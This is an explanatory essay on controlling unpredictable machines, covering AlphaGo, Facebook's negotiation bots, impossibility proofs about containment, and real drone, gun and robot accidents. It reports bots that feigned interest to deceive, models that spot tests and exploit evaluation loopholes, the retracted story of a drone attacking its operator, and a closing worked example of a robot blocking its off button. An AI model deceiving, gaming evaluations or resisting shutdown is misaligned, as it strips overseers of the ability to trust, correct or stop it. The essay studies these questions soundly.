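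Nobody had planned Move 37, and it might never have happened. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that training involves several sources of randomness. AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move while playing itself, and a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might never have tried such moves.

A machine can follow strict rules, with no randomness, and still be hard to predict because it is too complex for anyone to take in as a whole. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. Stokhof (2021), in *Unpredictability*, makes a similar point about the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could not predict the moves of the computer Deep Thought. Someone could in principle predict a machine of this kind by running an identical copy on the same inputs, but this often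 takes as long as waiting to see what the machine does.

AlphaGo remained under control throughout. It could not move the stones, so a DeepMind researcher placed them by hand. He could have refused, and his colleagues could have switched the program off. It was also pursuing the goal they had set, which was to win at Go by the rules. Only its way of winning was surprising. If the researchers had accepted only moves they could foresee, the program would have played no better than they did.

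The team had less control over the result. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind rates as equally unlikely, and it helped him win. The team had full control for the goal of making AlphaGo play legal moves and stop when told, but not enough for the goal of making it win every game.

### The chatbots that stopped writing English

Facebook's chatbots were far less capable than AlphaGo, but they caused more alarm. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wanted to build programs that could bargain with people. Two agents had to split a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each agent, but each had its own values for the objects and could not see the other's. If they failed to agree, neither scored anything.

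The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against another copy of itself and rewarded it according to the deals it reached. When both copies learned this way, they drifted away from English. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, reproduces some of their dialogue. One agent writes "i can i i everything else", and the other answers that balls "have zero to me to me to me", repeating the last two words several more times.

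The agents' reward depended on the deal they made. The researcher Dhruv Batra, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, said they had no reward for sticking to English. He compared the result to the shorthand that groups of people develop. For instance, an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of something.

Lewis and colleagues stopped the second copy from learning, so the first had to bargain with a partner that still wrote like a person. They also trained the first copy on human dialogues again, making one such update after every four based on reward.

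The paper and a Facebook post both described the drift and the first remedy in June 2017. The post also explained that simultaneous training on humanlike language kept the program from developing its own. The panic came at the end of July. Gizmodo collected headlines such as "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" and one reporting that engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun newspaper asked whether machines were taking over, and an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

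Mike Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked or shut the project down. The team had stopped some experiments in which the bots were not using English as people do, and had changed the training. The Independent reported that the researchers stopped the programs because they wanted different behaviour, not out of fear. A Facebook spokesperson gave the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* and said the system was experimental and not part of any product. Batra, quoted by Business Standard, objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI system.

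Facebook's staff had an interest in calming people down, so their word alone would be weak evidence. But the paper and the post, which appeared weeks before the headlines, give the same account. Both present the drift as a technical nuisance and explain how to prevent it.

The episode was still a small example of the problem that worried Wiener. The researchers wanted good deals negotiated in English but rewarded the agents only for good deals, and that is what they got. Lewis and colleagues had complete control over whether the programs ran but less over how they bargained, as two other results show. Both results remained after the correction and arguably deserved more newspaper coverage. The agents sometimes pretended to want a worthless object so that they could later "concede" it, although nobody had programmed them to deceive. They also became stubborn. When bargaining with people, the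 original imitator reached agreement in 76.5% of negotiations, while the agent with reward training and an added ability to plan ahead reached agreement in only 57.2%.

### Control without prediction, and prediction without control

Two small calculations show how the properties come apart even when there is no doubt about the facts.

Suppose the warehouse robot from earlier should drive along the middle of an aisle. Let *x* be its distance from the middle in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step, the robot can steer by an amount *u*, and the uneven floor pushes it sideways by a random amount *w*, which is equally likely to be anything between -0.2 and 0.2. Its next position is

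*x* + *u* + *w*.

The robot measures *x* and steers back by the same distance, so *u* = -*x*. This cancels the old error and leaves only the latest push. The robot therefore always stays within 0.2 metres of the middle, although nobody can predict which side of the line it will be on next.

Without steering, the pushes accumulate. Some cancel others, so the typical error (the root mean square, an average that counts large errors more heavily) grows with the square root of the number of steps. One push has a typical size of 0.2/√3, or about 0.115 metres. After 100 steps, the typical error is ten times as large, about 1.15 metres, which would put the robot into the shelves in many aisles. The floor is equally unpredictable with and without steering, so the difference in error comes only from the correction.

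Now take a robot that balances on two wheels. The further it leans, the faster it tips, and its motor can push back only so hard. If *x* is its lean in degrees, the next lean is

1.5*x* + *u*,

where *u* has to lie between -1 and 1. Nothing here is random. The table follows the robot from two starting points, with the motor pushing back as hard as it can until the robot is upright.

| Step | Starting at 1.8 | Starting at 2.2 |
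|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 3.52 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 4.28 |

The boundary is at 2 degrees, where the lean would grow by exactly 1 degree in a step and the motor can remove exactly 1 degree. A robot that starts below the boundary recovers, while one that starts above it keeps tipping further. If the robot starts at 2.2 degrees, its lean after *n* steps is 2 + 0.2 × 1.5ⁿ, which passes 13 degrees at the tenth step. The motor cannot prevent this fall, even though the formula predicts every step of it.

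The robot in the aisle doesn't need to predict the next push, but it does need information about where it is and how its steering will move it. Its engineers can promise that it will stay clear of the shelves only if they know that no push exceeds 0.2 metres. Control therefore requires some prediction, but much less than a forecast of everything the machine will do.

### When ignorance matters

Philosophers who study responsibility have reasons to tie knowledge more closely to control. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who is responsible when a machine causes harm that the people involved did not foresee. On the usual view, a person is responsible for something only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Both conditions are harder to meet when machines act independently.

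In earlier work, Porter and her co-authors described the two conditions as two kinds of control. Causal control concerns what a system does, while epistemic control concerns how it does it and requires people to understand how the system gets from its inputs to its decisions. For example, engineers have causal control over whether a car they build can overtake, but they lack epistemic control if they do not understand how the car will use this ability.

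Learning can make a machine harder to test and its failures harder to investigate. Regulators who approve an ordinary aircraft or car test an early example and assume that the thousandth will behave the same way. If each machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the thousandth may behave differently, and tests on the first will show less about it. When something goes wrong, investigators may struggle to tell whether the mistake was in the design or in what the machine learned.

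Porter imagines a robot that helps care home residents stand up and adapts its pressure and speed to each person. One day, a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower makes noise outside. For no reason anyone can identify, the robot pulls too hard and too fast, and wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

The phrase "epistemic control" has the drawback of making every gap in understanding a loss of control by definition. On a strict reading, DeepMind's researchers lost some control at move 37, but they did not need to know where a particular stone would go as long as the program played by the rules and tended to win. The staff of the care home do not know whether the robot will hurt someone, which is exactly what they need to control. How much a gap in knowledge matters depends on whether it includes the outcome people care about.

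Porter traces responsibility for Tom's injuries back to the people who decided to delegate the task, including those who designed and approved the robot, even though they no longer had control or knowledge by the time it acted.

### Can people control what they cannot predict?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that sufficiently intelligent machines will be impossible to predict and therefore impossible to control reliably. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than people, even if they know its final goals.

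He supports this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could predict every decision such a system makes. She could then make all the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no one can predict all its decisions.

The step from prediction to control appears in Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, who set out Yampolskiy's account of four kinds of control. If the warehouse supervisor orders a robot to clear an aisle, it might:

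- follow the order literally and push a worker out of the way along with the boxes (explicit control);
- use common sense and move only the boxes (implicit control);
- work out that she wants the evening truck loaded on time, and move only what blocks the route (intention-based control);
- decide without any order what she would approve of, and do that (delegated control).

Literal obedience is dangerous. Each further step down the list may make a foolish result less likely, but it also leaves more to the robot's judgement and so makes its actions harder to predict. In this account, people trade control for safety with each step, and they can't fully control any system with some autonomy because they can't reliably control actions they can't predict.

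The proof is not enough to support this conclusion. It rules out predicting every decision, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy's longer treatment of the subject, concedes that statistical prediction is still possible. Spectators who could not have guessed one of AlphaGo's moves could still have guessed, after it won the first two games, that it would probably win the match. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision must be intelligent enough to have made it. But as Turing's remark suggests, someone might predict what a machine will do by patient calculation, or by running a copy of it.

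The robot in the aisle also shows that control does not require exact prediction. Its steering works whatever the next push is, because the floor's pushes have a known limit and do not depend on how the robot steers. Control would be much harder if the floor tilted in response to the steering and counteracted it.

AlphaGo answered each of Lee Sedol's moves with one selected to beat him. He could not foresee those answers, and he lost four games out of five. AlphaGo stayed under DeepMind's control but left Lee with very little control over the games. If a highly capable system ever worked against the people in charge of it, they would be in Lee's position rather than DeepMind's. Yampolskiy's conclusion is much more plausible in this case, but it then depends on conflicting aims as well as unpredictability. Uuk and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a system that actively resists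 correction "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable, and they exclude the second kind from their assessment.

Their own definition is less careful on this point. They define loss of control as occurring when developers can no longer reliably "predict or steer" a system's behaviour. If either failure is enough, DeepMind lost control of AlphaGo even while its researcher was placing the stones. But if both are required, the runaway truck does not count, because its driver can predict its path.

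Statistical prediction assumes that a machine will behave in use as it did in tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use, and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A thousand good test results are less reassuring about a system that can detect tests than about a lift, which behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present.

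### A limit on judging programs

Another argument for a link comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume the best case, in which people can state with complete precision what counts as preventing harm. They then ask whether a program could inspect any program and its input beforehand and always decide correctly whether running it would harm someone.

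No such inspector can exist. The proof relies on a result of Turing's from the 1930s, that no procedure can decide for every program and every input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It goes as follows:

1. Take any program *T* with any input *I*. On its own, *T* only calculates, so it harms nobody.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has stopped, does something harmful.
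3. The new program does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs for ever.
4. A perfect inspector could examine the new program and decide whether it is harmful. Its verdict would also reveal whether *T* stops.
5. Turing showed that nothing can reveal this for every *T* and *I*. A perfect inspector is therefore impossible.

A warehouse robot could run a program of this kind, checking even numbers above 2 and driving into the shelves if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether the robot was dangerous, an inspector would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim from 1742 that there is no such number, is true.

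Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They define containing such a machine as stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Since nobody can always compute whether it would do harm, they conclude that containment is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it applies to far more than superintelligence. A related result, Rice's theorem, shows that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial question about what programs do, such as whether a password checker accepts only one password. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that they are safe. People still keep most of those programs under tolerable control by testing them, limiting what they can access and stopping them when they go wrong.

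The theorem also concerns an inspector that has to judge every possible program, but engineers don't have to accept every possible program. They can write one in a restricted form that lets them prove what it will do. This practice is known as formal verification, and Alfonseca and colleagues say people have used it for tasks such as train scheduling. The definition of containment requires the inspector to let every harmless program run. If people are willing to block some harmless programs, they can have an inspector that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe. That inspector would reject the robot that searches for primes, but a warehouse doesn't need that robot.

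One of the paper's examples now supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would never stop, but could not prove it. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. In 2024, however, an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled the question for every five-state program, with a computer-checked proof that all those that stop do so within 47,176,870 steps.

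Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and reject it for superintelligent machines. People would want such machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a program simple enough to verify could not deal with problems of that size. This is a serious objection to verifying a whole machine, but engineers can sometimes verify a small part and use it to limit what the rest can do. In the warehouse, a neural network that nobody fully understands could plan the route, while a short, verified program between the network and the motors caps the speed whenever the scanner detects a person. The program would enforce the cap whatever route the network planned, but the scanner could still miss someone, and the proof would not cover that.

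This works because a warehouse robot can do physical harm only through its motors, and engineers can say which speeds and forces are dangerous. A general-purpose AI system that advises doctors or writes software can do harm through anything it writes, and nobody can list the harmful sentences in advance because the same sentence may help one patient and kill another. The reply to the impossibility proof is therefore stronger for robots than for general-purpose AI.

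### When surprise becomes loss of control

In the examples of successful control so far, people or machines noticed an error and corrected it. This method works only after an error has happened, so it fails if errors arrive faster than anyone can correct them, or if a single error does irreversible damage.

Porter describes a self-driving car on a tree-lined street, where striped shadows make it slow to detect a child who has run into the road. The car then signals its passenger to take over, but she has too little time to react, and it hits the child. With ten more seconds, a passenger might have stopped in time, and she would have kept control even though the event was just as surprising.

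Delay can also make corrections cause new errors. Suppose the robot in the aisle steers by a measurement that is one step old. It corrects an error that has already changed, so it overshoots and swings from side to side. After 100 steps its typical error is about 0.95 metres, not much better than the 1.15 metres of a robot that does not steer. If it corrects only half of the old error at each step, its typical error stays at about 0.18 metres. A slow supervisor may therefore do best to make small corrections, provided that errors grow slowly enough for these to keep up.

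Combining the two earlier calculations shows how much unpredictability a controller can handle. Suppose the balancing robot also receives a random push of up to 0.2 degrees in either direction at each step. Without pushes, the motor could recover from any lean below 2 degrees. With them, recovery is certain only below 1.6 degrees and a fall is certain only above 2.4. Between those angles, the result depends on chance. Larger pushes shrink the safe range further, even though the motor is as strong as before, and if they can exceed two-thirds of a degree, even a robot that starts upright may eventually fall.

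A quick response does not help when an error is irreversible. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Ibo van de Poel (2023) accepts that people will never foresee everything an AI system might do. Careful design can prevent some unintended consequences. Others stem from things nobody could have known, or from events and choices that have not happened yet, and a system that keeps adapting to its surroundings is especially prone to both. He remarks that designers would not need to build such a system to learn if they could predict how it would develop. He therefore wants them to keep its development correctable, for example by storing earlier versions so that people can restore one that behaved acceptably.

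Van de Poel asks only that the system's development be reversible, since requiring all its effects to be reversible would be unrealistic. The care home could restore last week's version of the lifting robot, which might protect the next resident, but Tom's shoulders would still be injured. Autonomous weapons raise the same problem, since their first mistake may kill someone.

For harms like these, people have to rule out the error beforehand, which they can sometimes do without predicting the behaviour that would lead to it. Van de Poel's example is a chain saw that runs only while its user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it. The designers can't know when a user will be careless, but they have made it much harder to saw off a hand by accident. He thinks the loss of freedom is worth it for a chain saw, but he would not apply the same approach everywhere, because a machine that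 people can use in only one way gives them fewer ways to intervene when it does something its designers did not expect.

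## How do physical robots get out of control?

Operators have lost control of real machines through faults as ordinary as a dead radio or a broken pin. People's remaining options depend largely on which part of the control loop fails.

Headlines about runaway robots often confuse malfunction, misuse and loss of control. A machine malfunctions when a part or a program does not do what its designers intended. People misuse a machine when they operate it in a way or place it wasn't made safe for. Both can lead to a loss of control, but they don't always. For example, a robot with a jammed arm has malfunctioned but may still be easy to switch off. A robot can also injure someone who stands too close even when it is working perfectly.

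### A drone that stopped responding

On the morning of 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched an unmanned fighter plane from Point Mugu, on the coast north-west of Los Angeles. The plane was a Second World War Hellcat that the Navy had converted to fly by radio as a target for missile tests. Alan Pollack, a local historian, writes in Cougar News that controllers were to steer it by radio from the ground until it was airborne, when a "mother plane" would take over. The drone stopped responding to its controllers. Empty ocean lay ahead of it, but according to The X-Hunters, a two-man team that found the wreck in 1997, it made a climbing turn towards Los Angeles.

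Two Scorpion jets took off to shoot down the drone. They carried 208 unguided rockets between them and no cannon. Because the drone kept turning, the crews chose the automatic firing mode designed for attacks in a turn, but the rockets did not fire because of what engineers later found was a design fault. The crews then tried to aim manually, but someone had removed the jets' gun sights a month earlier, apparently because the automatic system made them unnecessary. They fired all 208 rockets in three passes and missed every time.

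The rockets started several brush fires, the largest of which burned about 350 acres. Another fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant, and it took 500 firefighters two days to bring the fires under control. A woman and her six-year-old son were at home in Palmdale when a piece of shrapnel came through the front window, bounced off the ceiling and ended up in a cupboard. Nobody was hurt. The drone flew on until it ran out of fuel, then cut through three power lines and crashed in the desert.

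The Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'* gives two possible causes, a failed transmitter on the ground or a failed receiver in the aircraft. Either would have kept the controllers' orders from reaching the plane. This was a clear loss of control, since nobody could direct or stop the drone before it crashed. The attempt to bring it down caused all the damage except that to the power lines. In hindsight, the Navy would have done better to leave the drone alone, but it had turned towards the city twice and nobody could know where it would come down.

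### A return routine that did not run

Later drones usually carry a program to follow if the radio link fails. Some circle until their operators restore contact, and others fly home. The program itself can also go wrong.

The Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that can weigh about 1.4 tonnes. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it should have returned to base but veered north-west. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who put it about 40 miles from the city. The operators moved to a second ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at a nearby airfield, and nobody was harmed.

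The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The software dropped the routine, and the helicopter continued on its course. If so, the fault resembles a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Such faults are hard to find by testing because they appear only when the timing is exactly right to trigger them. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006.

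This account comes from the Navy's investigation of its own aircraft, but the Navy had little to gain from inventing a mistake in its software. The malfunction caused a temporary loss of control. While nobody could steer the helicopter, it kept transmitting a code for lost communications, so air traffic controllers knew about the problem. Unlike the crew at Point Mugu, the operators had a second station that worked.

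According to The Register, operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and could not regain it. The drone also failed to follow its safety procedures. An American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border into a neighbouring country.

Washington Post journalists used more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records to try to determine how often large military drones crash. According to AFP (2014), they counted 418 American drones lost or damaged in major crashes between September 2001 and the end of 2013, 194 of them in the most serious class. The causes included mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014), which carried the investigation, reports that none of the accidents had killed anyone, though some came close.

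In November 2008, Major Richard Wageman lost control of a Predator drone, which crashed into an American base in Afghanistan. He told investigators that he had seen only tents and feared he had killed someone. The investigators could not determine the cause but thought that wind and an aggressive turn by the pilot had contributed. Other drones vanished while cruising and were never found. The total of 418 therefore includes engine failures as well as aircraft that ignored their operators, so it is not a count of runaway drones.

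### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape. The official account describes a mechanical failure similar to a broken gearbox, although the case often appears in lists of robots that killed people.

Lekota (2007), then minister of defence, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The gun at the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others continued firing, which was normal practice. When its crew started again, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in less than a second.

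The first newspaper reports described the accident differently. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch, but also reported that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. The length of the burst matters because a better stop control might have saved lives if the gun fired long enough for someone to reach it, but no control that depended on a person could have helped if it fired for less than a second.

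The gun had two modes. In electric mode, a computer kept the barrel within set boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrel in place. Lekota said all eight guns were in manual mode that day, so no computer should have been aiming them.

In January 2008, Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. This may explain how a gun in manual mode could swing by itself. The board found sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota complained that the manufacturer, which he did not name, had never told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign.

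The police reached the same conclusion about the cause. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that both inquiries cleared the software and found no human negligence. It says the gun fired eight shells in two seconds, so even the figures attributed to the minister differ between accounts.

People still dispute whether anyone was at fault. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, fittings that keep it from turning outside a set arc, seemed not to have been in place. He said they would also have cut off the gun's power. Young did not have the inquiry's evidence, but his question is a good one, because the broken pin explains why the gun turned but not why nothing blocked it. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, later asked the same about the gun's fixed safety pins. By then the army had completed its report but had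 not published it, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

Based on the published findings, Lohatla was a mechanical malfunction that left the crew with no control and ended before anyone could respond. If the end-stops were missing, it was also misuse. Calling the gun a robot misrepresents the cause, because the sensing and deciding that might have made it one played no known part in the deaths.

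### Humanoids among spectators

Several incidents in 2026 involved humanoid robots performing for the public. The best known happened on 1 June at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, in western China. In the video that Futurism describes, a robot in a blue clown wig roundhouse-kicks a child in the audience in the stomach, and the child doubles over in pain. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that staff were slow to respond. Both outlets identify the robot as a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists that identification as only likely. The database also notes that the robot was doing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers.

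The video of the kick does not show what command the robot was given. TechRadar's *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* says that robots like this usually combine remote control with prepared moves. An operator may have started a kicking routine too close to the children, in which case the robot worked as designed and people misused it. Or the robot may have strayed from its intended path, which would be a malfunction. The incident would be a loss of control only if the people in charge had been unable to stop or redirect the robot, and the reports do not describe anyone trying to do so before the kick.

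Two other children were hurt that year, one of them in a shopping mall in Shaanxi, where a dancing robot hit the child in the face with its arm and continued its routine. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this partly to "AI malfunction", because the robot failed to detect the child. But a working robot would do the same if it was built to play back a dance without checking for obstacles. The entry is an AI-written summary, so its wording is weak evidence of a malfunction. The experts it mentions want rules requiring collision avoidance in public robots, which would help whether or not this one was faulty.

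The worst injury happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei province, where a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) reports that the museum's operator reached a settlement with her family. The settlement does not establish what went wrong, but a barrier keeping spectators out of the robot's reach would probably have prevented the injury.

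In a video from December 2025, a man in a motion-capture suit, which records his movements, was directing a humanoid robot that copied them after a short delay. He shadow-boxed and kicked the air, the robot moved in front of him, and its copy of his kick hit him in the groin. Futurism's *Hacky Sack* attributes the explanation of the suit and the delay to the person who first posted the video. If this explanation is correct, the robot did what its operator directed it to do, and he was hit because he was standing within reach of the kick.

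Robots also crashed in Beijing in August 2026, before and during the World Humanoid Robot Games. Open's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* (2026) describes a sprinting robot that ran into a safety barrier during training and appeared to fold in half. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists other failures during the preparations, including robots that thrashed about, and mentions property damage but no injuries. At the Games, a robot beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record time and then hit a wall, according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026).

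Stopping is difficult at these speeds. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that the fastest robot finished in 8.64 seconds, an average of about 11.6 metres per second. If it could slow down by 3 metres per second every second, it would need about 22 metres to stop from that speed. If a person took half a second to notice a problem and press a button, the robot would cover almost 6 metres more before it began to brake.

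According to Open, the robot had learned in training to run but not to stop. If that is right, it was out of control for its last few metres like a truck with failed brakes, since everyone could see where it was going but it could not stop. This loss of control was real but brief, and the barrier limited the damage to the robot.

### What the injury figures count

Factories have much longer accident records than robot shows. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a government census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to check that a robot was involved. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, used a similar method on insurance claims from a state system that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. *Robot-related injuries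 in the workplace* used severe injury reports submitted to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined accidents that injured operators in South Korea.

| Place and period | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths at work involving a robot | 41 |
| United States, 2015–2022 | Robot accidents causing severe injury | 77 |
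| Ohio, 2001–2020 | Robot-related compensation claims, including one for a death | 1,076 |
| South Korea, 2009–2019 | Robot accidents that injured an operator | 369 |

The figures cover different kinds of harm, so they cannot show which country is safer, but they do show that deaths are rare. The United States had fewer than two a year. Its total stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, even though annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and 85% of them involved no more than a week off work. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may explain the fall. This is plausible, but the claims alone cannot prove it because they do not show how many people were working near robots.

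Counting such cases without reading them gives too high a total. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns records of both a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and an employee who died of natural causes in April 2023.

For the United States, nobody can reliably say what share of these accidents involved a machine doing something unexpected, because neither the death census nor the Ohio claims record it. Layne found that in 32 of the 41 deaths, or 78%, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. That count includes robots that were following their normal program, so the share that did something their engineers would not have expected is probably much lower. Many of the injuries in the Ohio claims had little to do with losing control of a robot. At least 19% of the claims involved a robot with its power off, and about a fifth of all claims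 came from strains and overexertion, such as lifting parts.

The individual cases suggest that workers were often surprised by the machine's routine movements. In 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting it down, and its arm struck him. Another climbed on top of a robot to look for tools, and the moulding machine started its next automatic cycle. A third was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again and crushed him. In all such cases that Layne describes from federal and state investigations, nobody had fully shut down the robot and locked its power off.

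Many of the deaths involve maintenance, which Layne found mentioned in 24 of the 41 cases. Where the records gave the type of work, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs bring people inside the fence that otherwise protects them, and they often begin when the robot is still. A robot waiting for a signal looks the same as one that is switched off. Installation carries a similar risk. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* describes the death of a contractor who was installing a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, in 2015.

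Most such cases fit misuse better than loss of control, as long as "misuse" doesn't put all the blame on the person who died. Employers decide how long a shutdown can hold up production and whether workers have the training and locks to shut a robot down properly. Someone could have stopped these robots before the worker went in, but once the arm was moving, the person it was about to hit usually had no control over it.

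A robot can also be dangerous because it senses too little. In 1979, a robot arm that fetched parts in a car plant struck and killed a worker, the first known American victim of a robot. The arm kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

These figures cover only people at work. They would not include a child injured at a robot show, and as more robots operate outside factories, workplace records will miss more of the people robots injure.

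### The drone that did not kill its operator

None of the machines in these cases is known to have acted to stop people from regaining control, but in 2023 news outlets reported that an American military drone had done so by attacking its operator.

The story began with a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May. The society published a summary of the conference, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). According to its passage on Hamilton, which Gizmodo reproduced, "one simulated test" gave an AI-enabled drone the task of destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. Because training had taught the AI that destroying the sites was the preferred option, it treated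 the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator in the simulation.

Others repeated this as fact. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* said in its headline that an AI drone "attacks operator to achieve mission", without mentioning a simulation, and called the event a test. Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

On 2 June, the society added a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) copied. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the supposed simulation was only a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, whether real or simulated. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir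 over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) carries a press report of the retraction from the following day.

The reports of the test traced back to a talk by an Air Force officer, and his withdrawal of the claim left them with no evidence, even though an officer has an obvious reason to deny such a test. No drone was involved, so the case is neither a loss of control nor a malfunction.

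Hamilton may still be right that the outcome is plausible. A designer who rewarded a drone for destroying targets, and gave it no reason to respect a refusal, would be making the mistake that Wiener warned about in 1960. But the drone would also have to work out that the refusals came from the operator, and be able to attack her. A thought experiment can assume both, so only a test can show whether a real system would behave this way. Researchers have since run some tests, including one with a robot dog.

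## Why might a machine resist being stopped, and has any done so?

The reasoning behind Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment applies to almost any machine that pursues a goal, even one without fear or malice. Researchers worked it out well before they had machines that might act on it.

### From a goal to staying switched on

Suppose the warehouse robot's software always picks the action that it predicts will move the most shelves on average. There are 100 shelves left, and a 10% chance that the supervisor will switch the robot off before it starts. If the software leaves the off button alone, the average is 90 shelves. If it could block the button in the time it takes to move two shelves, the average would be 98. It would therefore block the button, even though nobody programmed it to survive, only because staying on lets it move more shelves.

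A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if its goal is a good one, because staying on helps with fetching coffee, moving shelves and curing diseases. Stuart Russell put it briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game*, a later paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016), traces the argument to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If shutdown rules out every other outcome, then for most possible reward functions a machine does better on average by avoiding shutdown. "Most" here covers every reward function that someone could write down mathematically, but engineers don't choose rewards at random, so the proof doesn't show how likely a particular product is to resist.

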